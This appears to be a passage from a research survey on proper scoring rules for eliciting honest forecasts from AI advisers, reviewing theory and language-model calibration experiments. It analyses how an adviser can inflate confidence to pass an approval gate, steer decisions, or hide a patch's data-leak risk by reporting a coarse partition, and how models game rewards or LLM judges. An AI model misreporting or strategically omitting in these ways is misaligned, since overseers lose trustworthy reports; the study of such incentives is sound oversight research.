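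A reserve separates agents in this way under every strictly proper score. Its position depends only on the score curve, the break-even point and γ/β, not on how common good and bad requests are. For the curve p² and a break-even point of 0.4, no reserve exists once γ/β exceeds 0.36, because even a report of 1 then loses the break-even agent too little score to deter it. The overseer can compensate by approving reports of 1 only some of the time and rejecting all others. At γ/β = 0.72, approving reports of 1 half the time makes the break-even agent indifferent again.

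The log score always has a reserve, because the penalty for a false claim of certainty is infinite. In the courtroom example, if β = γ, a prosecutor who knows that a defendant is innocent will report 0.5 to a judge who convicts at 0.5, since the penalty for the lie is only 0.69β. If the judge raises her threshold to the reserve, 0.965, the penalty rises to 3.35β and he stays honest. She must keep to that threshold, because if she sees that he ran a blurred investigation and goes back to convicting at 0.5, he can persuade her as before.

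The overseer's approval rule can be gradual, as long as it is steep enough. In the running example the minimum slope is 20/3, so the probability of approval can rise linearly from 0 at a report of 0.55 to 1 at a report of 0.70. If the slope is slightly below the minimum, the overseer's loss grows with the cube of the shortfall, so small shortfalls are nearly harmless.

### What inflation does to the number

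Reports can be wrong even when the screening is correct. If beliefs are spread evenly, agents that inflate their reports to 0.70 succeed only 55 percent of the time. Lovén and Tarkoma distinguish an approval gate, where nobody uses the number after the decision, from uses such as a triage score that a clinician reads. The clinician has no threshold that compensates for the inflation, and averaging several forecasts doesn't remove it if they are all biased in the same direction. An overseer who asks for a full posterior in order to use its probabilities has the same problem.

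Checking outcomes reveals large inflation much sooner than small inflation. To detect an inflation of size Δ, the overseer needs on the order of 1/Δ² outcomes. Up to a constant factor, that is about a dozen for an agent that reports 0.70 when it believes 0.40, and over a thousand for one that reports 0.70 when it believes 0.67. A cluster of reports at exactly 0.70 would be easier to notice, but it would show only that some agents were inflating, not which ones or by how much.

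The overseer also has to know γ/β. If it is actually 0.16 and she sets the bar as if it were 0.09, agents with beliefs as low as 0.3 pass. The reserve calculation covers one decision with a yes-or-no outcome. When a report contains several probabilities, the reserve is a boundary in the space of possible reports rather than a single number.

### Removing or outweighing the stake

Lovén and Tarkoma take their basic model from Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), in which the overseer can change the payment instead of the bar. In the paper's example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park, or rent a banquet hall if the forecast chance of rain is too high. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if she rents it. If the mayor knows the size of the kickback, she can pay the forecaster a proper score and deduct the kickback whenever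 she chooses the hall. His total payoff then equals the proper score, so he again does best by reporting honestly.

Lovén and Tarkoma prove that, in their approval model, this deduction is the only way to make honesty optimal while still acting on the report. Every payment scheme that does so is equivalent to a proper score minus exactly γ for approval. They add that where a reserve exists, the deduction leads to no better decisions than the reserve does. But the deduction also makes the reported probabilities honest, which is a reason to prefer it for someone who wants to use the probabilities themselves.

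If the mayor doesn't know the exact kickback, she can't guarantee honesty, but Boutilier shows that small errors do limited harm. If the payment uses the curve p² and her deduction is wrong by 0.01β, the forecaster misreports only when his belief is within 0.1 of her threshold, where she is nearly indifferent between the park and the hall. The harm depends on how sharply the score curve bends near the threshold, so a designer who knows where the overseer's decisions change can add curvature there to reduce it.

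A developer can deduct an approval reward that it put into an AI's training, but it is much harder to deduct a preference that the developer doesn't know the AI has. Lovén and Tarkoma assume that the overseer cannot deduct the stake at all, because a training pipeline has already fixed the reward and the agent has no budget from which to pay a charge.

Making β very large counters the adviser's interest in the decision and requires only an upper limit on the stake, but it fails if the adviser can influence how someone later grades its report. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) shows that advice will be honest if the margin by which honesty beats the best lie exceeds D + 2Lε. D is the adviser's interest in the decision, L is the most that a change of grade can alter its payment, and ε is the most that its own report can shift the probabilities of the grades.

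Suppose payments range over 1 unit and honesty beats the best lie by a margin of 0.06. If ε is 0.02, influence over the grade can reduce that margin by up to 0.04, leaving 0.02, so multiplying all payments by a little over 50D is enough to meet the condition. If ε is 0.05, the possible loss is 0.10, which exceeds the margin. Larger payments increase the margin and the loss by the same factor, so the condition fails at any scale. This risk is real when a language model does the grading, so Della Penna wants the grade to come from evidence that the adviser's report cannot affect, such as hidden tests or later audits.

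### When the report decides which forecast counts

An adviser with no stake in the decision can still have a reason to steer it. Suppose the overseer asks how likely the pump is to last the winter if she repairs it and if she replaces it, then chooses the better option. She will never observe the outcome of the other option, so the adviser can say anything about it that doesn't change her choice. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) reports a proof by Othman and Sandholm that no scoring rule is strictly proper when the forecasts determine the action with certainty. The overseer can at most give the adviser a strict incentive to be honest about the action she takes.

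Chen and Kash show that randomising the decision solves this problem. A strictly proper rule exists if every action always has some chance of being chosen. One such rule divides the score for the chosen action by the probability of choosing it. Suppose the overseer takes the action the forecasts favour 95 percent of the time and the other action 5 percent of the time. She multiplies the score by about 1.05 in the first case and by 20 in the second. On average, the forecasts for both actions count equally, whichever action they favour.

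Randomising has several drawbacks. In one case out of 20 she knowingly takes the action that looks worse, which may be unacceptable if that action is dangerous. If training caps the reward, she also has to shrink the basic score by a factor of 20 to keep the largest reward under the cap. An accuracy weight of 10γ then falls to 0.5γ, well below what honesty required in the courtroom example. Randomising also does little to offset an adviser's stake in the decision. Chen and Kash assume that the expert doesn't care which action she takes. If the adviser does care, a report that tips the decision still raises the chance of its preferred action from 5 to 95 percent, so nine-tenths of the stake remains.

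Rewarding improvement over an earlier forecast introduces another distortion. In an example by Othman and Sandholm, a trader in a prediction market believes that two options have success probabilities of 0.80 and 0.75, while the market gives 0.80 and 0.30. The trader earns nothing by correcting 0.30 to 0.75, because the decision-maker still picks the first option and never tests the correction. If the trader reports 0.81 for the second option instead, she picks it, and the trader earns a reward because 0.81 is much closer to 0.75 than 0.30 was. An AI rewarded for its log-score gain over the overseer's prior would have the same incentive, because its report determines which option she picks and therefore which of her prior forecasts it is scored against.

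In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study an adviser that recommends an action and forecasts its results to an overseer who always follows the recommendation. Suppose the best action has four equally likely outcomes and another action always leads to the same bad one. Honest forecasts earn an expected Brier score of −0.75 for the best action and 0 for the bad one, so the adviser recommends the bad action. Because its forecast is honest, the overseer can't detect the problem by checking the forecast's accuracy.

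They prove that an overseer who wants good recommendations can strictly reward the adviser for revealing only the expected value to her of an action's results. She cannot also reward an honest variance or an honest probability for each outcome, so she cannot strictly reward a full posterior on the consequences of a recommended action unless she randomises. They propose giving or selling the adviser shares in the overseer's project, so that it wants the project to go well. If the price rises with each share, the adviser stops buying when the price passes the expected value of a share, which reveals that value.

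In practice a compromise may be good enough. Suppose the adviser earns the overseer's utility plus an accuracy score that always lies between 0 and w. It will never recommend an action that is more than w worse for the overseer than the best one, because the accuracy score can't make up a larger difference. A smaller w improves the recommendations but weakens the incentive to work out the rest of the posterior. Hudson's approach has two advisers compete, so that one gains what the other loses. Della Penna reports that this can remove the incentive to steer towards predictable actions. If both advisers know the same things, a more predictable action doesn't raise their combined payoff, which is always zero.

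### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also affect events directly. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Customers read the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their money. If the AI reports a probability p, the actual probability of a run becomes

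f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

A report p is honest if it is correct once the AI has made it, so that f(p) = p. Such a report is a fixed point, and the fixed points in this example are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The expected Brier scores follow from the formula.

| Report | Actual chance of a run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.082 | −0.156 |
| 0.10 | 0.100 | −0.180 |
| 0.60 | 0.600 | −0.480 |
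| 0.90 | 0.900 | −0.180 |
| 1.00 | 0.946 | −0.108 |

The AI scores best by announcing that a run is certain, which makes one almost certain, even though it has no stake in the bank's failure. Under the log score, its best report is instead about 0.97, which makes the chance of a run about 94 percent. The convex curve that rewards an adviser for learning about the world also rewards it for making events more predictable, if it can change them.

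The exaggeration extends beyond this example. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under mild conditions the best report is almost never a fixed point. They show that its error is at most the strength of the report's influence times the slope of the score curve, divided by the curve's curvature. For a yes-or-no question under the Brier score, the error of any best report strictly between 0 and 1 equals its distance from 0.5 times the rate at which the actual chance changes with the report. If raising the report by 10 percentage points raises the actual chance by 1 point, a best report of 0.9 is off by 0.04. In their simulations of a toy model, errors above 5 to 10 percent were common.

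For yes-or-no questions, a designer can make the error as small as she likes by choosing a curve with enough curvature relative to its steepness, such as G(p) = e^(−kp) with a large k. In the bank example with k = 10, the best report is about 0.06 and the chance of a run is about 9 percent. This curve favours the outcome in which the bank survives, and its mirror image would favour a run, so the designer has to know which she prefers. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small when there are more than two outcomes, as there nearly always are in a full posterior.

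They also consider training methods that give the adviser no credit for its influence, which is also the aim of Scientist AI, a proposed system that only explains and predicts. One such method repeatedly refits the adviser to the outcomes that followed its previous report. This leads to a fixed point, and in the bank example the first report determines which one. A first report below 0.6 drifts down to 0.1, and one above 0.6 drifts up to 0.9. Both final reports are honest, but in one case the bank probably fails. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) instead adds audits to a model of yes-or-no forecasts and constructs a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation.

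### Forecasting each action separately

Sometimes no honest forecast exists, because announcing any forecast makes it wrong. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a government that imposes social distancing if the forecast chance of a large Covid-19 outbreak is above one half. In the paper's simplified model, the outbreak happens exactly when there is no distancing, so a forecast above one half prevents it and a forecast of one half or less guarantees it.

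Asking the adviser for a separate forecast for each action resolves this. The adviser can say that an outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it, and both statements stay true whatever the government does. Boeken and colleagues prove that, for an overseer who knows only which factors affect which others, this is guaranteed to work only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the factors it is conditional on. For example, forecasts conditional on government policy would not be enough if people also read them and chose to stay at home.

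Even when conditional forecasts are well defined, ordinary proper scores can fail to elicit them, because the report still determines which action the overseer takes and therefore which forecast she scores. Randomising the decision addresses this, with the drawbacks already described. Boeken and colleagues also propose scoring the adviser on an unbiased estimate of the gap between its forecast and the actual probabilities, so that it gains nothing extra when outcomes are predictable. For a yes-or-no question, two independent outcomes that follow the same report are enough. If yes counts as 1, no counts as 0, and p is the reported probability of yes, the penalty is (first outcome − p) × (second outcome − p), which on average equals the squared difference between p and the actual probability.

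Suppose two similar banks have separate customers who all read the same forecast. Under this penalty, reports of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 have an expected penalty of zero and every other report has a positive one, so the AI has no incentive to exaggerate and no reason to prefer or avoid a run. If there is only one bank, the overseer cannot calculate the penalty. She could instead ask for forecasts conditional on how much money customers withdraw, or keep the forecast from the customers.

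## What scoring rules have achieved in language models

The guarantees so far assume an adviser that maximises its expected reward exactly. Training only pushes a language model towards higher reward, on a limited set of questions with known answers. Researchers have applied proper scores to models that give a single confidence figure for an answer, to models that spread probability over several answers, and to free text.

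### Calibration and informativeness

Most of these experiments report a calibration error. To compute it, researchers sort a model's answers into bins, usually ten, by stated confidence. They take the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, then average the gaps across bins. A perfectly calibrated model has an error of 0.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell one case from another. In the courtroom example, an adviser that reports a 0.3 probability of guilt for all 1,000 defendants is perfectly calibrated, because 300 of them are guilty. Two other measures reflect how well a forecaster separates the guilty from the innocent. The first is the average squared error, which papers on language models call the Brier score; lower is better. The second is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen guilty defendant has a higher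 reported probability than a randomly chosen innocent one, with ties counting as half.

| Reports | Calibration error | AUROC | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 for everyone | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| After the prosecutor's persuasive investigation | 0 | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| After a full investigation | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

The prosecutor's investigation is as well calibrated as the full one, so a good calibration figure is no evidence against persuasion.

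The top row also supplies a benchmark. If a fraction b of answers are correct, a model that always gives b as its confidence has a mean squared error of b(1 − b). A model's confidence figures are informative about individual answers only to the extent that their error is lower than this.

### One confidence figure per answer

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a model loses nothing by guessing or sounding sure. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) also has the model state a confidence q, and subtracts the squared error of q from the reward. The model then earns 1 − (1 − q)² if it is right and −q² if it is wrong. The paper calls this method RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards).

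This is the courtroom rule with the curve p², applied to "the answer is correct" instead of "the defendant is guilty". Unlike the prosecutor, who couldn't change who was guilty, the model can raise its chance of being correct by choosing a better answer. If it honestly reports its probability p of being correct, its expected score is p², which is highest when it gives the answer most likely to be correct.

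Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each answer depends on facts from two paragraphs mixed in with irrelevant ones. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model often had good reason to be unsure. They tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

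| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a second model trained to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Adding the score barely reduced accuracy and removed nearly all the calibration error on familiar questions. On unfamiliar ones, it more than halved the error left by correctness-only training, but the remaining average gap of 21 percentage points is large. Results were similar in a second run, on mathematics problems, where calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10 in mathematics and from 0.49 to 0.25 elsewhere. Accuracy was 0.2 points lower in mathematics and 1.6 points lower elsewhere.

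The gain in information was much smaller than the gain in calibration. On HotpotQA, RLCR lowered the squared error from 0.37 to 0.21. But a model that is right 62.1 percent of the time would score about 0.235 by reporting 62 percent confidence in every answer. Most of the improvement therefore came from the model no longer claiming near-certainty, and only about 0.025 came from distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

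Part of the effect comes from the prompt, which asks the model to write out its doubts before it gives a figure, but the prompt alone does little. The model trained only on correctness still had a calibration error of 0.34 with the prompt, while the RLCR model reached 0.09 without it.

#### When the log score rewards a wrong answer

Damani and colleagues prove that their method works with any proper score whose penalties are bounded, provided the bonus for a correct answer is large enough. The log score's penalties are unbounded, so it can favor a deliberately wrong answer. If the bonus is 1 and the best available answer has a 40 percent chance of being right, a model that gives that answer with 40 percent confidence has an expected score of 0.40 − 0.67, or −0.27. If it instead gives an answer it knows to be wrong, with a confidence of 0, it scores 0. With this bonus, the wrong answer scores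 higher whenever the best answer has less than about a 65 percent chance of being right. A larger bonus lowers that threshold but never eliminates it.

They tested this with a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and could either predict the next one or give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. Under the Brier reward, it was right 34.4 percent of the time, with a calibration error of 0.02. Under the log reward, it learned to give the invalid answer nearly every time, so its accuracy, calibration error and squared error were all 0.00.

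*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by fixing the answer first and training only the confidence figure that follows it. It caps the log penalty for numerical reasons. The main model, Llama-3-8B, was trained on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and gave its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. Calibration error fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63.1 percent. An AUROC of 0.86 means the confidence figures separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well, unlike those for HotpotQA.

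A probe, which is a classifier trained on the model's internal activations, did slightly better on calibration (0.019) and slightly worse on AUROC (0.82). The model's activations evidently already contained much of the information, and the scoring rule taught the model to express it. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) supports this reading, finding that training a model to state its confidence sharpens a structure that was already present.

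Outside trivia, the results of Bani-Harouni and colleagues were mixed. The calibration error fell from 0.45 to 0.11 on medical exam questions but stayed at about 0.29 on common-sense questions. AUROC rose on both, but only to 0.66 and 0.64. Their training also improved calibration in other models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, though two versions of Qwen2.5 still had calibration errors of 0.13 and 0.15 on the trivia questions those models had trained on.

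#### Later variants

*RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the reward of correctness minus squared error but has the model report confidence in its reasoning as well as its answer. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trains accuracy and confidence as separate goals, and its confidence reward isn't a standard proper score. The model tries each question several times. The confidence target for each attempt combines the share of attempts that succeeded with whether that attempt did, and the penalty is the absolute difference from that target rather than the squared difference.

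Suppose the target gives equal weight to the group's success rate and the attempt's own outcome, and the model succeeds on 70 percent of attempts but can't predict which. The target is then 0.85 after a success and 0.35 after a failure. A report of 0.85 minimizes the average absolute distance to the target, but it overstates the model's chance of success by 15 percentage points. With squared distance, the best report would be 0.70. The method also avoids this bias if the target is the group's success rate alone.

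In every case the model reports only the probability that its answer is right. The report doesn't divide the remaining probability among the other possible answers.

### Several answers at once

One way to get a distribution from a single-answer model is to ask it the same question many times and record its confidence in each answer. If only one answer can be right, these confidences should add up to no more than 1. For Damani and colleagues' model, the sums clustered around 1 on HotpotQA but often exceeded 1 on unfamiliar questions, because the model was confident in answers that contradicted each other.

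Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, ask whether a model can describe its own spread of answers in one go. An ideal response would be "probably Paris, but possibly Marseille or Toulouse", with the weights matching how often the model would give each answer. Their measure, SelfReflect, works as follows:

1. They draw 50 answers from the model, and separately obtain its summary of the possibilities.
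2. They draw further answers from the model and hide one word at a time.
3. A second language model predicts each hidden word twice, once after reading the summary and once after reading the 50 answers.
4. The score is the average distance between the two predictions. A summary with the same information as the 50 answers would get 0.

A validation test of SelfReflect compared good summaries with ones that were accurate but left out some possibilities and details. SelfReflect scored the complete summary higher 94 percent of the time. A language model asked to judge the summaries directly chose the complete one 48 percent of the time, no better than chance, so one AI may be unreliable at checking another's report for omissions.

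Across 20 models, prompting for a summary of the possibilities did not reliably score better than taking the model's single most likely answer. For Qwen2.5-72B, the largest Qwen model tested, the most likely answer scored 91 (in thousandths; lower is better), a summary scored 94, and a summary after step-by-step reasoning scored 96. The score improved to 84 when the model drew 20 sample answers and then summarised them. Four models trained to reason showed the same pattern.

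On 36 percent of questions, Qwen2.5-72B's step-by-step summary listed several possibilities even though its sampled answers all agreed. So the model can describe its distribution reasonably well when it is given the samples, but it can't do so without them.

SelfReflect also compares a summary only with the answers the model would give, which the evidence may not support. If a model gives the same wrong answer 50 times, a summary that repeats that answer gets a perfect score. However, the sample-based summaries contained the true answer more often than the single answers did (76 percent versus 71 percent).

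#### Training for several answers

In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) extended RLCR to three answers per question, each with its own confidence. The reward was the number of correct answers minus the average squared error of the three confidences. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical cases, HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, and short programming tasks.

In the medical cases, where several diagnoses can be correct, the sets contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 for three separate attempts by a model trained with RLCR to give one answer. But the top diagnosis was correct less often, 43 percent of the time instead of 55. On the programming tasks, the first answer was correct more often, 48 percent of the time instead of 27.

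The medical results also show that a model can be well calibrated without being very informative. The calibration error for the top diagnosis was 0.01, which is close to perfect. But the squared error was 0.24, only slightly better than the 0.245 that a model would have scored by assigning 43 percent to every patient's top diagnosis. A doctor would learn how often the model is right overall but very little about which patients it is right about.

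The model failed differently on HotpotQA. Its three confidence figures tended to add up to 1, which left almost no probability for all other answers combined, although the correct answer was among the three in fewer than 30 percent of cases. The reward does penalise this, but Puri and colleagues found that training never moved the model far enough from this habit for it to receive the higher rewards that smaller totals would bring. Its top-answer calibration error was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the model that gave one answer.

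Strict properness says which report earns the most. It doesn't guarantee that training will find that report.

*SanSi* (2026) comes closest to having a model report a probability for every cell of a fixed partition. The model assigns probabilities to a given list of options, and one option is sampled. The reward is 1 if that option is correct and 0 if it is wrong, minus the probability the model gave it. An option given a probability of 0.9 thus yields a reward of -0.9 if it is wrong and 0.1 if it is correct. On average, this changes the model in the same direction as training on the Brier score would. Over three runs, accuracy averaged 71.7 percent and the calibration error 0.076, compared with 72.0 percent and 0.093 for ordinary supervised training. The improvement in calibration is small because the supervised version was already fairly well calibrated.

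Even a perfect result of this kind would cover one question at a time. Confidences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 in three diseases don't determine how likely a patient is to have two of them together. If the diseases can occur in any combination, there are eight possible states, and a full posterior gives a probability for each.

### Scoring free text

A written report can mention things that nobody thought to put on a list, but a scoring rule needs numbers. *ElicitationGPT* (2024) uses a language model to convert one into the other. Suppose the waterworks adviser writes a report on the pump, and an engineer later opens the pump and writes up what she finds. The general method is:

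1. A language model breaks the subject into separate points, such as whether the bearing is worn, and reads the engineer's finding on each.
2. It checks whether the adviser's report affirms each point, denies it or doesn't mention it.
3. An affirmation becomes a probability of 1, a denial becomes 0, and silence becomes the prior.
4. A proper scoring rule compares these numbers with the engineer's findings and combines the results.

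If the language model reads both texts correctly, the text score is as proper as the numerical rule behind it. Padding, flattery and an assured tone don't improve the score, because they don't change how the model reads any point. Bluffing worsens the score on average. For example, suppose the prior probability of a worn bearing is 0.3 and the penalty is the squared error. An adviser that believes the probability is 0.5 expects a penalty of 0.50 if it claims the bearing is worn and 0.29 if it leaves the bearing out.

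The conversion is coarse, however. In this example, the adviser's best strategy is to affirm the point when its belief is above 0.65, deny it when its belief is below 0.15, and say nothing in between, so the overseer can't distinguish a belief of 0.7 from certainty. To recover more of the posterior, the language model would also have to interpret phrases such as "probably" as numbers.

*Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (2025) also reduces text to numerical reports, then searches among proper rules for one that agrees well with human graders. If graders care more about the shaft than the paintwork, for example, a designer can give the shaft more weight without making the rule improper, as with the pump tests. One rule in the search counts only a single point from the text, so it has the same drawback as the classroom rule of Li and colleagues.

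#### How text scores can fail

It would be simpler to have a language model grade the report directly. In *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with others on seven datasets of peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. They damaged texts in six ways, such as deleting every other sentence and having a language model fill in the gaps plausibly. They also tried six ways of raising a text's score without adding information, including adding filler sentences, changing the style, making the verdict more favourable, and making claims stronger or vaguer. A good score should fall after the damage and shouldn't rise after the manipulation.

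Language-model judges agreed best with human ratings but were vulnerable to the manipulations. Scores based on mutual information, which measures how much one text reveals about another, were much less vulnerable. One such score, GEM, is the log-probability that a language model assigns to the reference text when given the candidate text, minus the log-probability it assigns without the candidate. This is a gain in log score, but the probabilities come from a separate model that is given the adviser's text, rather than from the adviser.

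The protection comes from the same fact about garbling that made proper scores favour full evidence. Rewriting a text without new knowledge of the subject can't increase the information it shares with an independent reference. But a program can only estimate that information. If the estimate is off by at most ε on average for both original and manipulated texts, a manipulation can raise the expected score by up to 2ε. Xu and colleagues warn that ε may be large for manipulated texts, which differ from those the estimator handles well.

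The paper's most reliable score splits the reference review into separate claims and asks a language model whether the candidate review supports each one. It then subtracts the candidate's support for claims from an unrelated review. This cancels the credit for remarks that fit almost any review, such as "The paper is clearly written," but not for specific ones, such as "The second proof assumes what it sets out to show."

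All these scores measure agreement with a reference text. If the engineer never looked at the shaft, the adviser gains nothing by describing it, and if she makes the same mistake as the adviser, the mistake goes uncorrected and doesn't lower the adviser's score. Her write-up also has to be independent of the adviser's report, as Della Penna requires, so she shouldn't read the report before she opens the pump.

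### Training without a stake in the decision

The experiments by Damani, Bani-Harouni, Puri and their colleagues based rewards on answers, confidence figures and, in some cases, formatting, but not on what a reader did next. Cheng and You's persuasion experiments instead rewarded a change in the listener's stance, regardless of accuracy.

Some training methods include a reader. Bani-Harouni and colleagues describe LACIE, in which a speaker model's reward depends on how a listener model interprets its expressions of confidence. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), an overview, lists a related method that bases the reward on a simulated reader. Both methods aim at better-calibrated language, so they use the reader to test whether the wording conveys the right confidence, not as a target to persuade into an action that the speaker prefers.

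These results also come from questions with known answers. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that a deployed model may get no reward for an honest answer, so its honesty has to persist without scoring. The tests on unfamiliar datasets are only indirect evidence about this, since they show whether calibration carries over to new subjects but give the model no incentive to report miscalibrated probabilities.

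*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) also derives a formula for the inflation that an approval gate causes. The RLCR reward would be convenient for testing it, because it already has the curve p². A developer could add a bonus each time a reader accepts the model's answer, then check whether the stated confidences cluster at the reader's threshold for accepting answers.

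## Choosing which distinctions to report

A strictly proper score gives the adviser a reason to answer a question honestly, but it doesn't determine which question the adviser answers. The earlier argument that scoring leaves no room for persuasion relies on a state space fixed in advance and a report that covers every state in it. Many reports use a coarser partition, either because the overseer didn't ask for a finer one or because the adviser chose the partition.

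### The patch

Suppose an AI writes a software patch, and the overseer will approve it if the probability that it both fixes the bug and leaks no customer data is at least 0.8. The AI reports a probability of 0.9 that the patch fixes the bug but doesn't report the chance of a leak. The overseer assumes that 5 percent of patches that fix a bug also leak data, so she calculates 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 and approves the patch. But the AI has studied the code and believes that this patch, if it works, has a 40 percent chance of leaking data. The AI's own probability that the patch meets both conditions is therefore 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, well below the overseer's threshold.

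| | Fixed, no leak | Fixed, leak | Not fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer before the report | 0.475 | 0.025 | 0.50 |
| Overseer after the report | 0.855 | 0.045 | 0.10 |
| AI's belief | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.10 |

(She would refuse a patch that doesn't fix the bug whether or not it leaks, so those states can share a cell.)

A reported 0.9 probability that a patch fixes the bug is compatible with any probability from 0 to 0.9 for "fixed, no leak". The report is still complete and honest on the partition into "fixed" and "not fixed", and any other number would have had a lower expected score. Checking the AI's track record won't expose this omission either, since nine in ten of the patches it rates at 0.9 do fix the bug.

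The overseer's 5 percent estimate may even be correct on average. Suppose she receives 800 patches, each with a 0.9 chance of fixing its bug. The AI knows that 700 of them cannot leak and that the other 100 each have a 40 percent chance of leaking if they work. On average, then, 5 percent of working patches leak. If the AI reports only the chance of a fix, the overseer rightly believes that each patch has a 0.855 chance of being good, and she approves all 800. With the full report, she would refuse the 100 that might leak. The AI has hidden 100 bad cases among 700 good ones, which is the same method the prosecutor uses.

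Feng and colleagues offer a way to measure how much someone can lose by relying on such a report. Their "informativeness gap" between two forecasters is the largest advantage one has over the other in any yes-or-no problem where each action's payoff differs by at most 1 between the two outcomes. The gap between the full report and the one that omits leaks is about 0.08 per patch.

Answering more questions separately doesn't always help, because separate answers leave out how the outcomes depend on each other. If two pumps each have a 0.1 chance of failing this winter, an overseer who treats the failures as independent puts the chance of losing both at 0.01. But if the pumps share a power supply that causes every failure, the chance of losing both is 0.1.

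Senkov and Kerman (2024), in *Changing Simplistic Worldviews*, study how to persuade someone who treats correlated events as independent. In their example, a company wants to continue a project only if it is profitable, while its consultant wants it to continue only if it is sustainable. The company knows that the chance of profit is 0.40 and the chance of sustainability is 0.65. The chance of both is 0.30, but the company multiplies the two figures and gets 0.26. The consultant knows this and designs an investigation with the mistake in mind.

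The mistake helps the company, which makes the right choice 64.3 percent of the time instead of 60 percent. The company underrates the chance that the project is both sustainable and profitable, so the consultant has to give it better evidence about profits before it will agree to continue. Senkov and Kerman prove that ignoring the connection helps the receiver exactly when it makes the states in which both sides want the same thing seem less likely. When it makes those states seem more likely, weaker evidence is enough to persuade the receiver. The patch's overseer is similarly too optimistic, since she overrates "fixed, no leak".

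### What the score pays for

An adviser with no interest in the decision may still leave out leaks, because of how the score treats finer partitions. The probability that the patch works and leaks is the probability that it works times the probability that it leaks if it works. Logarithms turn products into sums, so

ln P(fixed and leaks) = ln P(fixed) + ln P(leaks, given fixed)

By the chain rule for the log score, the finer report's score equals the score on the coarse question plus a score on the follow-up question, which counts only if the patch works. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the second score can't raise the total. In the patch example, it lowers the expected score by 0.9 × 0.673, or 0.606.

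| Report | AI's expected log score | Expected log score of the overseer's prior | Log-score gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed or not | −0.325 | −0.693 | 0.368 |
| All three cells | −0.931 | −1.799 | 0.869 |

An AI that receives the raw score and picks its own question will therefore pick the coarse one. It would do better still with a single cell, "the patch either works or doesn't", because it can honestly assign that a probability of 1 and get a perfect score of 0. The raw Brier score has the same defect: it falls from −0.18 to −0.57 when the AI adds the distinction. Better evidence still raises the expected score on a fixed question, but a finer partition makes the question harder.

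The log-score gain reverses the incentive because it subtracts the score of the overseer's prior on the same partition, and a finer partition lowers that score too. By the chain rule, the expected gain on three cells is the expected gain on two cells plus 0.9 times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the AI's leak rate of 40 percent and the overseer's 5 percent. That divergence is 0.556, so the distinction adds 0.50 nats. Since a divergence is never negative, refining the partition never lowers the expected gain, and raises it whenever the AI disagrees with the overseer about the detail.

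Under the log-score gain, an AI that leaves out a distinction gets the same score as if it had endorsed the overseer's assumption about it. If the AI reports 0.9 for a fix and adds the overseer's assumed leak rate of 5 percent, the same extra term enters both its score and the prior's, so it cancels whether or not the patch leaks. Every report on a coarse partition is thus equivalent to some report on the finest one. If the AI believes the leak rate is 40 percent, leaving it out is therefore equivalent to misreporting it as 5 percent, and loses an expected 0.50 nats compared with reporting 40 percent.

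Under the Brier score, an adviser can gain more by reporting fewer distinctions. The expected Brier gain is the sum, over the cells, of the squared difference between the adviser's probability and the prior. Suppose an adviser's evidence moves the pump's probabilities from 0.6 to 0.4 for "sound", from 0.3 to 0.4 for "worn" and from 0.1 to 0.2 for "cracked". Reported separately, the two faults contribute 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 to the gain. Merged into "faulty", they contribute 0.2² = 0.04, so the adviser gains more by hiding which fault it suspects. Under the log score, the separate report has the higher expected gain, 0.092 compared with 0.081 for the merged one.

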